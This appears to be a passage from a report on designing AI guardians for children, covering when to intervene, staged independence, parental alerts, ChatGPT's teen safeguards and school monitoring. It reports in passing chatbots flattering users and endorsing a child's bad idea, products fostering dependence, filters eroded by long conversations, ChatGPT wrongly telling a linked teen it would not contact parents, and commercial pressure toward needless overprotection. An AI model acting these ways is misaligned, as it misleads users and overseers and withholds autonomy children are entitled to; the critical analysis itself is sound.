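Children now learn to wait and to cope when nobody is free, but an AI guardian would always be available. The teenagers who valued constant access could also come to depend on it, and one had a panic attack after waking to find the site down. *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) describes an AI toy with a flat battery that told a five-year-old to find a charger. The child began searching the house, and the toy never suggested asking an adult.

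An AI guardian would also remember almost everything. That could help it notice a slow decline, but forgetting can help parents see how a child has changed. A father who knew his daughter as a timid four-year-old gradually loses that impression as he gets to know her at twelve, while a system might keep treating her as timid because it still relies on the old records. This is speculation, since no AI guardian has records that go back that far.

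The guardian's memory might not be reliable. Users of companion chatbots described repeating details that the chatbot kept forgetting, and finding old chats gone. When an update changed one character's personality, a user described the character as dead. Parents change too, but rarely overnight, and not because of a company's update.

A flaw in a popular guardian would affect millions of children at once, far more than one overprotective parent could. Suppose the guardian raised every child's anxiety by 0.1 standard deviations, too little for any family to notice. If anxiety scores follow a bell curve and 10% of children were already above some level of concern, about 11.9% would be above it afterwards, or roughly 19,000 more children in every million. A correction could reach every child using the guardian just as quickly, which is an advantage over trying to change parents one by one.

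Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. We can learn little about this problem from research on overprotective parents, who say no too often. One parent on Reddit described a chatbot that went along with a daughter's bad idea and looked for ways to make it work. Making an AI warmer can strengthen this tendency to agree, according to research that Namvarpour and colleagues cite.

Even a guardian that disagreed with a child would have no needs of its own, such as comfort or a turn with a toy. Shah and Murphy-Reuter describe the argument that children learn empathy and resilience partly from friction, such as hurting a friend's feelings and having to make up. It is unknown whether children lose anything by spending time with an AI. They report that in a review of more than 30 publications on children and AI, only about 5% of the research explored relationships and attachment.

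Finally, a company would own the guardian. Most parents want their child to need them less each year, but a company loses a customer when that happens. One user of an AI companion kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable, and a company can profit from that kind of dependence without intending it.

The company's incentives are mixed. With a flat monthly fee, it has to pay for the computing power used in every extra hour of conversation, so it may prefer a child who uses the guardian little but never cancels. Parents could also switch to a product that teaches better, but they would have to know which one does, and they mostly see finished homework and a contented child. A guardian that gives away answers and always agrees with the child could produce both.

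### Which findings carry over

The size of the link between overparenting and distress doesn't carry over at all, because it probably owes a good deal to shared genes and to anxious children drawing protection. Findings about how parents affect children are more useful:

| Finding about parents | Does it apply to an AI guardian? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over a task removes practice | Yes | Experiments with both adults and AI as helpers |
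| Guilt and emotional pressure go with distress | Yes, if the system acts hurt or needy | Teenagers' accounts of companions |
| Children accept limits better with reasons than as orders | Probably, if they also have a real choice | Inference |
| Telling children that something is dangerous makes them more afraid | Possibly, and a guardian could warn far more often | Inference |
| Taking over suggests that the child can't cope | Possibly, especially if help is personalised | Inference, with a hint from Uppsala |
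| Anxious children draw more protection | Possibly, if the system adapts to their requests | Inference |
| Being watched deters misconduct | Possibly, if the child expects consequences; uncertain even for parents | Inference |
| Parents pass on fear through genes and frightened behaviour | No, though an anxious parent may choose the settings | Inference |
| Teenagers who tell their parents more behave better | No, if they tell the guardian instead | Inference |

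## When should an AI guardian step in, and when should it let a child make a mistake?

An AI guardian should let a child make mistakes that she can recover from and learn from, and should act fast when a mistake could kill her or do lasting harm. Most situations fall between these, and in them a question or a hint will often help more than taking over. A simple rule can help designers sort these situations and make them account for what a child loses when the guardian steps in. The rule is only an aid to thought, and nobody has tested it.

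### A rule for stepping in

The guardian should step in when

*p* × *H* > *L* + *T*

Here *p* is the chance of a harm that stepping in would prevent, and *H* is how bad that harm would be. *L* is the learning the child would lose if the guardian stepped in, and *T* is the trust she would lose in the guardian and in the parents who switched it on. *H*, *L* and *T* are measured in the same unit, the harm of one grazed knee. The numbers that follow are invented.

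Suppose the nine-year-old on her way to her friend's house runs along the top of a low wall. She has a 20% chance of falling and grazing her knee, so *p* × *H* is 0.2 × 1, or 0.2. If the practice in balancing is worth half a grazed knee to her, *L* is 0.5, and the guardian should stay quiet even if a warning would cause no loss of trust.

Further on, a van starts reversing out from behind a hedge as she is about to walk past. Suppose the chance that it kills her is 1 in 1,000, and that a death counts as 10,000 grazed knees. Then *p* × *H* is 0.001 × 10,000, or 10. If *L* is still 0.5 and *T* is 0.1, that is far more than the two combined, so her watch should sound an alarm at once. Most parents would consider a death much worse than 10,000 grazed knees, which strengthens the case for the alarm.

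The guardian should start to act when the chance of harm reaches (*L* + *T*) / *H*. If *L* + *T* is 0.6, this threshold is 60% for a grazed knee and about 1 in 17,000 for a death.

### Lost learning can be dangerous too

Safety is on both sides of the rule, because *L* includes the child's future safety as well as what she learns. A child who never judges traffic for herself will be in more danger when she has to.

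Suppose the watch tells the girl when to cross every road from age 9 to 11, and this lowers her risk of dying in traffic by 1 in 100,000 a year, or 3 in 100,000 in total. If relying on it leaves her with poor judgement, and this raises her risk by 1 in 100,000 a year when she goes out without it from 12 to 17, the watch will have added a risk of 6 in 100,000, twice what it removed.

She doesn't have to learn from near misses, though. *L* should count only what she would learn at that moment and couldn't learn more safely some other way. *L* is close to zero for the van behind the hedge, because she couldn't have seen the van coming. She can practise judging visible traffic with her father beside her. When a guardian finds a dangerous gap in a child's skill, it should protect her now and suggest practice for the weekend.

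### Where the rule can go wrong

Nobody can measure any of the four quantities precisely. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026), a review of 100 studies of AI and young people, cites a test in which even the best moderation software missed about a third of risky conversations between young people and AI. A guardian could stay silent because the danger is small or because its software missed it, and the child can't tell which.

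In clear cases, errors in estimating risk matter little. The chance of a fall from the wall would have to be three times higher before the guardian should speak, and the chance of a death under the van about 17 times lower before it should keep quiet. In closer cases, a small error can change the decision. If a climb carries a 1 in 200 chance of a broken arm, and a broken arm counts as 100 grazed knees, the expected harm is 0.5 grazed knees, just under the 0.6 from stepping in. At 1 in 150 it would be 0.67, and the guardian should step in. No guardian could tell those two climbs apart, but a wrong choice would do little harm because the two options are about equally good.

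Even a tiny chance of death could seem to outweigh everything else. Suppose a tall tree carries a 20% chance of a scrape, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a broken arm and a 1 in 10 million chance of death. Measured in grazed knees, the expected harms are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.001, which total about 0.3, low enough to let her climb. If her father counts a death as a million grazed knees, the total rises only to 0.4. If he counts it as 10 million, the risk of death alone comes to 1, and she has to stay on the ground. But if he used that figure consistently, he might also struggle to justify driving her to the park, since car journeys carry a small risk of death too.

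The rule also covers only one moment at a time, so it can miss losses that build up. Suppose that telling her "left" at a corner has a benefit of 0.1 in reduced worry and lateness, and a loss of 0.05 in learning and 0.01 in trust. Under the rule, the guardian should tell her. After 1,000 corners, the benefits total 100 and the losses seem to total 60. But she has never found her own way, and if that skill was worth 200, she has lost much more than she gained. Missing the first few chances to practice did almost no harm, because she could have learned at later corners, but the guardian gave her directions at those too. The chess players with their button got into trouble in the same way. Designers should apply the rule to habits as well as to single moments, for example by comparing directions at every corner with directions only after she has been lost for five minutes.

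### Why a company would overprotect

The company that sells the guardian has reasons to leave *L* out. If a child breaks an arm while wearing its watch, her parents find out the same day and may sue. If she can't find her way across town at fourteen, nobody can show that the watch is to blame, and her parents may conclude that she needs it more than ever. Without *L*, the threshold for a warning on the low wall falls from 0.6 to 0.1. The expected harm of 0.2 now exceeds it, so the watch tells her to get down.

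Chatbot companies already feel this pressure. eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI expanded its rules for teenagers while facing several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to suicide and psychosis. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), OpenAI promises to put teen safety first "even when it may conflict with other goals" and to treat users as under 18 when it is unsure of their age. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* describes its instructions for adult users as a balance of safety, helpfulness and autonomy, then adds further safeguards for teenagers without mentioning autonomy again.

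That priority is right for conversations about self-harm, where nothing a teenager could learn is worth the danger. But a guardian that applied it to climbing a low wall or missing a bus stop would leave a child very little to learn from. OpenAI recognises the risk of overprotection, since it also promises not to condescend to teenagers.

Commercial pressure can also lead a company to protect children too little. The company may profit from a child's dependence on its guardian, and dependence, like lost learning, develops slowly and is hard to prove. A bad guardian would therefore most likely step in too often to prevent grazed knees and too rarely when a child would rather talk to it than to her friends. Companies would find both failures harder to ignore if someone regularly measured what children can do without their guardians.

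### Between silence and blocking

A guardian has several choices between saying nothing and taking over. As the girl comes up to a road, it could do any of the following, from the gentlest to the most forceful:

1. Stay quiet and keep watching.
2. Ask what she has noticed: "What's moving on this street?"
3. Point her towards the danger: "Have a look behind that hedge."
4. Give advice with a reason: "Wait a moment. That driver can't see you."
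5. Sound an alarm.
6. Block the action or call an adult. A watch can't hold a child back from the kerb, but software can hold back a photo before she sends it.

If the guardian asks a question, the child still judges the situation herself, and her answer shows what she has noticed. If she says that the van's lights have come on, she has seen the danger and needs no more help.

An AI guardian shouldn't start with the gentlest help, as contingent tutoring does, when a child is at a road, because she may not get a second attempt. A van reversing at 10 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres in the five seconds it might take to ask a question and hear the answer. The guardian should ask its questions well before the child reaches the kerb and, in an emergency, sound the alarm without asking first.

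With several responses to choose from, the guardian should pick the one with the lowest total of remaining harm, lost learning and lost trust. Suppose a loose dog is trotting towards her. It has a 2% chance of biting her, and a bite counts as 50 grazed knees, so the expected harm is 1. With invented figures again:

| Response | Harm still expected | Learning lost | Trust lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
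| Stay quiet | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Ask her what the dog is doing | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Tell her to cross the road | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Call her father to fetch her | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.35 |

Telling her to cross passes the simple rule, because it prevents 0.9 of harm and its drawbacks come to 0.6, but asking her is even better. If the dog is growling and the chance of a bite is 20%, telling her to cross is the best of the four options, with a total of 1.6 compared with about 5 for asking.

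Parents and psychologists have suggested similar steps for online conversations. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 parents and experts in developmental psychology, and showed them real conversations between young people and characters on Character.AI. Many disliked flat refusals, which they thought would frustrate teenagers or send them elsewhere. They preferred "soft stops", such as having the character find a reason to leave a romantic scene. They also wanted the AI to ask about a teenager's goals and feelings before giving advice.

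These are opinions, and the study didn't test the ideas on teenagers. Soft stops may be too subtle, because a teenager could easily miss that a character who leaves the room is setting a limit. Research on autonomy support suggests that a limit with a stated reason would work at least as well.

The two groups also judged danger differently. Parents tended to treat a single mention of suicide or a single flirtation as high risk, while the experts looked for signs that a problem was recurring or getting worse. The rule allows for both approaches. One clear statement of a plan to die is enough to act on, because *p* × *H* is already very large. One gloomy remark after a bad day means little, but the tenth in a month means more, and a guardian with a long memory can count them.

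### How new drivers gain independence

The best-tested model of handing over a dangerous activity in stages is *graduated driver licensing*, which American states began to adopt in 1996. A new driver under 18 first drives with an adult, then drives alone with limits on driving late at night, carrying several young passengers, or both, and later drives without those limits. In the middle stage, the scheme restricts the conditions for driving, but the teenager still makes every decision at the wheel.

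The schemes seem to protect the youngest drivers well. Scott Masten and colleagues studied fatal crashes in all 50 states from 1986 to 2007 (summarized by the State of Connecticut, 2011). After adjustment for other differences, 16-year-olds had 26% fewer fatal crashes in states that limited both night driving and passengers than in states without such limits, but 18-year-olds had 12% more. For ages 16 to 19 together, the difference was only 3% and could be due to chance. According to MDedge, the researchers estimated a total of 1,348 fewer fatal crashes involving 16-year-olds and 1,086 more involving 18-year-olds, so the increase at 18 may have offset about four-fifths of the decrease at 16.

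One explanation is that some teenagers waited until they were 18, when most states drop the requirements, and then started driving with little practice. In California, the share of 16-year-olds getting a licence fell from 27% in 1986 to 14% in 2007, and Masten told KBIA that this had put more novices on the road at 18. If so, the schemes partly postponed the danger.

The rise at 18 may not be real, however. *Examining the Safety Implications of Later Licensure* (Foss, Masten and Martell, 2014) reports that most later studies didn't find it, and that teenagers rarely name the scheme as a reason for waiting to get a licence. The paper's own study followed about 1.65 million new drivers in California and North Carolina for up to three years. Those who got a licence at 16 under the new schemes crashed less than 16-year-olds had before, so the benefit wasn't only due to fewer 16-year-olds driving.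 For people who started at 17 or later, the schemes made almost no difference.

*Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) looks at practice more directly. It followed people who first took Ohio's driving test in 2018. Applicants under 18 needed 24 hours of classes, 8 hours with an instructor, 50 hours of supervised practice and at least six months with a learner's permit, none of which was required for those 18 or over.

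| Age when licensed | Had to complete the training? | Crashes per 1,000 drivers in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Yes | 129.7 |
| 17 | Yes | 158.3 |
| 18 | No | 179.9 |
| 19–20 | No | 156.2 |
| 21–24 | No | 130.5 |

The 16-year-olds crashed less than the 18-year-olds, and the gap was still 23% after Walshe and colleagues adjusted for income and education in each driver's neighbourhood. The training may not explain the whole gap. Drivers who started at 21 to 24 without any required training did about as well as the 16-year-olds, so maturity seems to matter too. Teenagers who wait until 18 may also differ from the rest in ways that the study couldn't measure.

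A 1983 trial in DeKalb, Georgia, tested behind-the-wheel lessons more directly, though it predates graduated licensing and today's training standards. According to Walshe and colleagues, a later analysis of the trial found about 13% fewer crashes in the first six months, but the benefit didn't last through the next year or two. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* cites a review of 34 studies, all observational, that found fewer crashes among teenagers under graduated licensing.

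Some governments have since introduced rules that also cover new drivers aged 18 or older. Ohio has required all new drivers under 21 to take the training since September 2025, according to WFMJ's *Ohio will require stricter driver training for those 18 to 20*. In October 2026, Northern Ireland started a scheme that covers new learners of any age, as 4ni's *Kimmins Meets St Colman’s Students Ahead Of Graduated Driver Licensing Launch* (2026) reports.

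A guardian could copy two features of these schemes. It could limit which streets a child uses and at what time of day, and let the child make the decisions within those limits. And its protection shouldn't end all at once on a birthday, as ChatGPT's teen protections do at 18. A girl whose watch had guided her everywhere until then would be about as unprepared as an 18-year-old who had never driven with an adult beside her.

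### By age or by shown skill?

Age limits are simple and hard to argue with, but children of the same age differ a lot. Yu and colleagues found that most interviewees who were open to some teenage romance with AI characters wanted maturity taken into account, although there was strong agreement that explicit sexual content was wrong for everyone under 18. International law includes a similar idea. ITU's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025) refers to children's "evolving capacities", meaning that they gradually become able to exercise their rights without adults.

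Unlike a driving examiner, a guardian could watch a child do the same thing hundreds of times. But if the girl crosses safely 30 times in a row, her rate of dangerous mistakes could still be as high as about one crossing in ten, at 95% confidence. It would take about 300 safe crossings to bring that limit down to one in a hundred. So the guardian should pay attention to how she crosses, especially whether she looks behind parked cars without a reminder.

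Going by skill alone also has a trap for timid children. A girl who always asks for help never shows that she can manage without it, so the guardian never withdraws it. Age could solve this by setting the point at which the guardian has to offer her some practice, while her skill decides when she moves on. For roads, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | The girl | The guardian | She moves on when |
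|---|---|---|---|
| 1, offered by about seven | Decides when to cross, with an adult beside her | Stays quiet | She checks properly without reminders |
| 2 | Crosses quiet streets alone in daylight | Asks questions before the kerb, sounds an alarm in an emergency | She has usually seen the danger before it asks |
| 3 | Crosses busier roads at the lights | Sounds an alarm in an emergency | She does as well on streets she doesn't know |
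| 4 | Goes out without the watch | Nothing | |

After a serious mistake, the child would go back one stage and be told why. Other dangers would need their own stages, since a child who is good with traffic may still be naive about strangers online.

### What parents, experts and children's rights groups ask for

Published principles for children's AI mostly support this kind of gradual handover. The parents in *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026) wanted their children to gain autonomy within limits set by adults. They expected to approve characters and topics, limit playing time, and change the settings as their children got older.

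*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) draws on consultations and a two-day workshop with companies, researchers and child-safety groups. Participants agreed on firm limits for everyone under 18, including bans on romance, hints that the AI has feelings, constant agreement and tricks to stop a teenager from leaving. Within those limits, Neugnot-Cerioli recommends "calibrated autonomy", with protections that change as teenagers develop, and argues that disagreement and embarrassment among friends are a useful part of growing up. Namvarpour and colleagues say users should be able to correct, pause or end their relationship with an AI companion.

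Children's rights specialists put the most weight on the child's say. UNICEF's *Child Centric AI* (2026) calls safety "the minimum requirement, not the goal" and asks for AI that encourages healthy independence. Zhao's *Designing for children's autonomy and agency in the age of artificial intelligence* warns that relying too much on protection can weaken a child's autonomy, but also that designers can overlook children's vulnerability if they assume children have adult abilities.

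The main disagreement is over who decides when a child is ready for more freedom. The parents expected to decide, while Zhao wants children's views to guide the design. There is also some disagreement over timing. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (2026) lists design tasks for each age group and, under emotional dependence, puts "autonomy promotion" at ages 19 to 29, which is far too late for a guardian that a child has had since she was four.

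A guardian can't determine from these principles how much risk of injury to accept for a given amount of learning, which is the hardest question it faces. The evidence behind the principles is also thin. Saha and colleagues found that most safeguards for young people exist only as proposals, and that tests of the rest often measure how well the software performs rather than whether it protects anyone from harm.

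### The case for strict protection

Vosloo and Aptel of UNICEF take a harder line in *Beyond algorithms* (2025). They write that "with childhood, there is no second chance," and argue that where there is doubt about part of an AI system, companies shouldn't offer it to children at all. Research on AI companions supports their caution. Saha and colleagues cite research in which companion chatbots responded badly to nearly 80% of simulated teenage crises, such as suicidal thoughts or sexual assault, and directed the teenager to suitable help in only 10%.

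Strict protection is clearly right for some dangers. A child learns nothing worthwhile from an abuser or a suicide attempt, so *L* is close to zero, and the harm may be permanent. A fixed rule is also safer here than a new calculation each time, because the guardian could get *p* badly wrong or a determined teenager could talk it out of acting, much as long conversations weakened the filters in some AI toys. For a short list of such dangers, the guardian should always act, even if doing so badly damages trust.

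Vosloo and Aptel's call for caution about new technology counts against frequent intervention by an AI guardian, at least until someone has shown that it does no harm. A watch that corrects a child all day is itself an untested influence on her childhood. People have much longer experience of children on low walls than of children with AI guardians, so the call for caution doesn't imply that a guardian should shield children from everyday risks.

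## What should an AI guardian tell parents, and who controls its record?

An AI guardian should tell parents when a child is in serious danger, and tell the child first if that is safe. It should leave most of her everyday life for her to share. When the danger is rare, even a good detector will raise more false alarms than true ones, so parents should respond to an alert by asking how she is, without assuming it is right. By 18 at the latest, she should control the record.

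### Why most alerts about rare dangers are false

Suppose a guardian looks after 10,000 teenagers, 100 of whom are in acute danger, for example because they are planning suicide. Its detector flags 90% of those in danger and 2% of the rest. These numbers are invented.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In danger | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not in danger | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

The guardian sends 288 alerts, and only 31% of them are correct. The detector is unlikely to flag any given safe teenager, but there are 99 safe teenagers for each one in danger. If only 10 of the 10,000 teenagers were in danger, it would send 9 true alerts and about 200 false ones, so 4% would be correct.

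A guardian would also check every day. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a day, it would wrongly flag about 31% of children within a year and 97% within ten years. To keep the ten-year figure at 5%, it would have to raise no more than one false alarm in about 71,000 days of watching. These figures assume that every child has the same chance of a false alarm each day, regardless of what happened on earlier days. In practice, a girl who writes horror stories might set it off every month while her brother never does, so fewer children would get false alarms, but some would get many.

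Human reviewers can screen out false alerts. If they read all 288 alerts and dismiss nine in ten of the false ones, but also one in ten of the true ones, parents receive 81 true alerts and 20 false ones, so about 80% are right. But the system then misses 19 teenagers in danger instead of 10, the alerts arrive later, and strangers read private conversations.

An alert that is right 31% of the time can still be worth sending. Most parents would want to know about a one in three chance that their son is planning suicide, and a false alarm does little damage if they respond with a calm conversation. OpenAI made a similar argument in *Introducing parental controls* (2025), accepting some false alarms as better than staying silent. The argument is much weaker for smaller dangers such as vaping, because if two in three alerts are wrong, parents will mostly be accusing children who haven't done it.

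### How ChatGPT's alerts performed

ChatGPT is the closest product on the market to a guardian that informs parents. It alerts parents with linked accounts about self-harm, disordered eating and violence. OpenAI is also starting to tell parents when it temporarily suspends a teenager's account, or when ChatGPT ends a conversation, because of a serious concern about violence.

The most detailed test of these alerts is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, the nonprofit that tested the AI toys. Its testers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before OpenAI launched the teen version and half after. The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

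To find out what triggers an alert, the testers created more than a dozen teenage accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They then posed as four invented teenagers who spoke openly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder for a few minutes to an hour. No parent's account received an alert.

OpenAI replied that new account links take several hours to activate and that most of the testing may have ended before then, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). OpenAI told the institute that the wait was about three hours, and added the requirement to its help pages only after seeing a draft of the findings. In NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), the institute's head, Tom Siegel, says that several of the accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts.

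Both sides have a point. The silent accounts are a serious failure if "several" means ten, but a weak result if it means two. Also, OpenAI only switched on its eating-disorder alerts on 10 September, so any earlier conversations about eating could not have triggered one.

In the institute's wider testing, parents' accounts received four alerts, all about accounts that had discussed sensitive topics for weeks. The institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. But those accounts had presumably also been linked for weeks, so the pattern fits OpenAI's explanation equally well. Before the launch, one alert came three hours after the first crisis-level message and another three days after. The two alerts after the launch arrived within an hour, but neither gave the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell how recent the danger was.

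The institute also tested whether ChatGPT referred teenagers to outside help. Child psychiatrists had identified 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a medical or mental-health professional, or a general medical service. ChatGPT named one in 77% of its replies before the launch and 74% after. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, though the institute notes that the underlying model may have changed between the two rounds.

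ChatGPT told the teenager to involve a trusted adult in 94% of the replies, so at least about three-quarters of the replies counted as missed referrals still included that advice. It is good advice for a teenager who has such an adult.

OpenAI disputes this finding too, saying its larger-scale data show that more hotlines were displayed to under-18s over the period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Even if that is true, the problem could remain, because a hotline helps only if it reaches a teenager who needs it. ChatGPT gave crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, an attention disorder, though the psychiatrists thought none of the prompts called for them.

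Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* states that the institute keeps full editorial independence. OpenAI's funding would be more likely to soften such a harsh verdict than to cause it, but Common Sense Media also campaigns for children's safety online, which could have the opposite effect. Still, parents probably shouldn't count on an alert the first time a teenager mentions a crisis.

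### What happened when schools watched what students write

American schools have much more experience with alerts. According to *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, nine in ten secondary teachers surveyed say their school monitors students online. One of the largest suppliers is Gaggle, whose software scans writing by about 6 million students on school accounts and devices. Gaggle's staff look at a screenshot of anything suspicious and alert the school if it might be serious.

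*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be nonissues, and over 200 came from homework. The two-thirds share is close to the one in the invented example, even though Gaggle's reviewers are supposed to filter out false alarms first. A former student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

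In Vancouver, Washington, monitoring software flagged nearly 2,200 students in a year, about 10% of the district. At an arts school there, it flagged about one in four students, according to *Why does my boyfriend hit me?* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025). Students who write fiction may be especially likely to set off the software. One girl had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene.

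Parents can buy similar software for a child's own phone. *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* reports that one such app, MMGuardian, has flagged over 1.5 million cases of possible imminent suicide risk. No one independent has checked how many were real, but if two-thirds were false, as in Lawrence, about a million would be false alarms.

The alerts have also helped. A counsellor in Vancouver told Bryan and Lurye that families often don't know about a child's troubles until the school calls. In another district near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking used Gaggle to ask for help, writing messages knowing that a staff member would read them. Officials in Lawrence say the software has caught dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

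Those officials may be right, but Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that the software reduces suicide or violence. A 2023 review by RAND, a research institute, found "scant evidence" of benefits or risks. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the review, says that more alerts won't prevent suicides if a school has too few counsellors to respond. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost about as much as one extra counsellor.

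The worst harms in these reports came from what adults did after an alert. Lurye describes a 13-year-old in Tennessee whose friends teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. She replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her before the morning was over. Her mother said she was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said he wished the school had treated it as a "teachable moment". In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of these may have saved a child's life, though others may have frightened children who were in no danger.

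A guardian that alerts parents avoids some of this, because parents are less likely than a school to call the police. They may still overreact, so an alert should come with advice on what to do next. The advice on OpenAI's help page is reasonable: ask about immediate safety, listen without judgment, and help the teenager reach someone they trust.

### Will children stop confiding?

A guardian can only report what a child lets it find out. If the girl from the walk, now fourteen, expects it to repeat everything to her father, she may stop telling it anything that matters. The research on disclosure found that teenagers keep things from their parents when they expect their parents to respond with unwanted control.

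Students who know about school monitoring describe doing this. One in Oklahoma told Bryan and Lurye she had stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. The Vancouver counsellor said students find a way around the software once they know it flags them. At Lawrence High, students weighing their words asked each other "Will this get Gaggled?", according to a Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database.

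These are only a few accounts, and journalists may look for students who object. The accounts show that some students change what they write, but nobody has measured how many of those students were in danger. Other children, like the student near Seattle, will confide *because* an adult is reading.

A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why this matters. Suppose 80 of the 100 teenagers in danger would write about it to a guardian that reports only emergencies. If the guardian catches 90% of those cases, parents hear about 72. Now suppose it shares every conversation, and only 40 teenagers still write about the danger. At the same 90% rate, parents hear about 36, half as many, even though they can read everything. The 40 who went silent also miss any advice the guardian could have given them.

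A company could try to avoid this by keeping quiet about its alerts. In one of the institute's tests, ChatGPT told the user of a 16-year-old's account that it wouldn't contact parents, even though the account was linked to a parent's. That promise might get a teenager to open up, but only until the first alert. Something similar happened in Durham, North Carolina, where a teacher promised confidentiality for an assignment on mental health without knowing that the school was trying out Gaggle. The software reported what one student had written. The school board dropped Gaggle in 2023, partly because it had damaged trust between students and adults.

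A guardian should explain at the start, in words a child can follow, what it will pass on and to whom. It should repeat this when a conversation turns serious. Some children will then hold back, but a guardian that hides the rule will lose their trust when they most need its help.

### Four ways to inform parents

| Approach | What parents get | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full logs | Every conversation | Parents may spot what the software misses | The child has no privacy |
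| Summaries | Topics, moods or progress | Quick to read | Can be wrong, or reveal a secret |
| Emergency-only alerts | Notice of serious danger | Most of the child's life stays private | Misses slow problems, depends on the detector |
| Telling the child first | An alert the child already knows about | The child can explain, or tell them herself | Takes time, unsafe in some emergencies |

Giving parents full logs makes some sense for a four-year-old, whose parents already overhear most of what she says, but little sense for a teenager. The logs would also be hard to use, since 30 messages a day adds up to about 11,000 a year. Most parents would soon ask the software for a summary.

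A guardian's summaries for parents work best when they cover skills. The guardian could tell a father that his daughter now checks behind parked cars without a reminder, which is useful to him and unlikely to embarrass her. If she has been talking a lot about a boy in her class, the guardian could keep that private and let her decide whether to tell her father.

*Emergency-only alerts*, which are close to OpenAI's approach, are the best basis for what a guardian tells the parents of teenagers. The institute wants the alerts to include the time and more detail about the conversation. Parents do need the time and some idea of how urgent the danger is, but they can usually act without the child's exact words.

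*Telling the child first* can be combined with any of the other options. The guardian might say to the fourteen-year-old, "I'm worried about what you've told me, and I think your dad needs to know tonight. Would you like to tell him yourself, or shall I?" This gives her a reason and lets her choose how he finds out, but not whether he does. If she tells him herself, he can ask questions and she can answer them, which is much better than his getting a notice on his phone.

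This also gives her a chance to correct a mistake. If the alarming text was a short story, she can say so before anyone calls her father. Suppose this clears half of the 198 false alarms and wrongly clears 5 of the 90 true ones. Parents would then get 85 true alerts and 99 false ones, so 46% of alerts would be right instead of 31%.

A guardian shouldn't rely on a child's denial alone, though. In another of the institute's tests, someone posing as a 13-year-old described hearing voices and not sleeping for three days, then wrote that it was all a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT recommended speaking to an adult but removed the disclosures from its memory. A guardian should have a trained person read the conversation before it accepts such a retraction. If a child may be about to act on a plan, the guardian should alert an adult at once and tell the child at the same time.

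No trial has compared these approaches, so the case for combining them rests on reasoning and on what students say about school monitoring.

### When home is the danger

All of this assumes that the parent is safe to tell. One of the institute's invented teenagers, a 14-year-old with an abusive father, wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The institute counted the missing alerts on her accounts as failures too. She needed help urgently, but an alert to her father might have made things worse.

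Full logs are most dangerous in homes like hers, because a child who tells the guardian about abuse would also be telling the abuser. Even a short alert can reveal too much. In Durham, an LGBTQ+ advocate told the school board that a self-harm alert had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. An alert can usually warn of the danger without giving the reason, which a guardian should leave out unless the child agrees to share it.

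An AI guardian also needs someone other than a parent to tell. OpenAI lets adults name a Trusted Contact, whom it may notify if it finds a serious concern about suicide. Teenagers don't have this option, and each can link to only one parent or guardian. A child could choose a second adult in advance, such as an aunt or a school counsellor. Someone would have to check the choice, because a child might name a friend of the same age, or an adult who is grooming her.

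If she has named nobody and describes abuse at home, the guardian should pass the case to trained people who can contact child protection services. False alarms are more serious here, because an unfounded investigation can badly hurt a family. That risk is a reason for careful human review and for asking the child what she meant, but it doesn't justify alerting the parent she is afraid of.

### What children's right to privacy requires

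The 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child protects children from arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy. It also gives them the right to be protected from violence and to have their views taken seriously. Privacy can therefore give way to safety, but only for a good reason.

In 2021, the UN committee that oversees the treaty published General Comment 25, which applies the treaty to technology. General Comment 25 says that digital surveillance of children should not be routine, indiscriminate or carried out without their knowledge, and that parents' monitoring should be proportionate and change as the child's capacities develop. The committee also warns that safety software can stop a child from reaching a helpline or looking up something sensitive, which is roughly what the student in Oklahoma described.

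A guardian that recorded everything a child did from the age of four would be hard to reconcile with this, even if her parents never looked at the recordings. One that checked for danger on the device itself and then discarded the data would be easier to reconcile. Reading a teenager's full logs every evening would probably fail the test of proportion, while alerting parents to a suicide plan should easily pass it.

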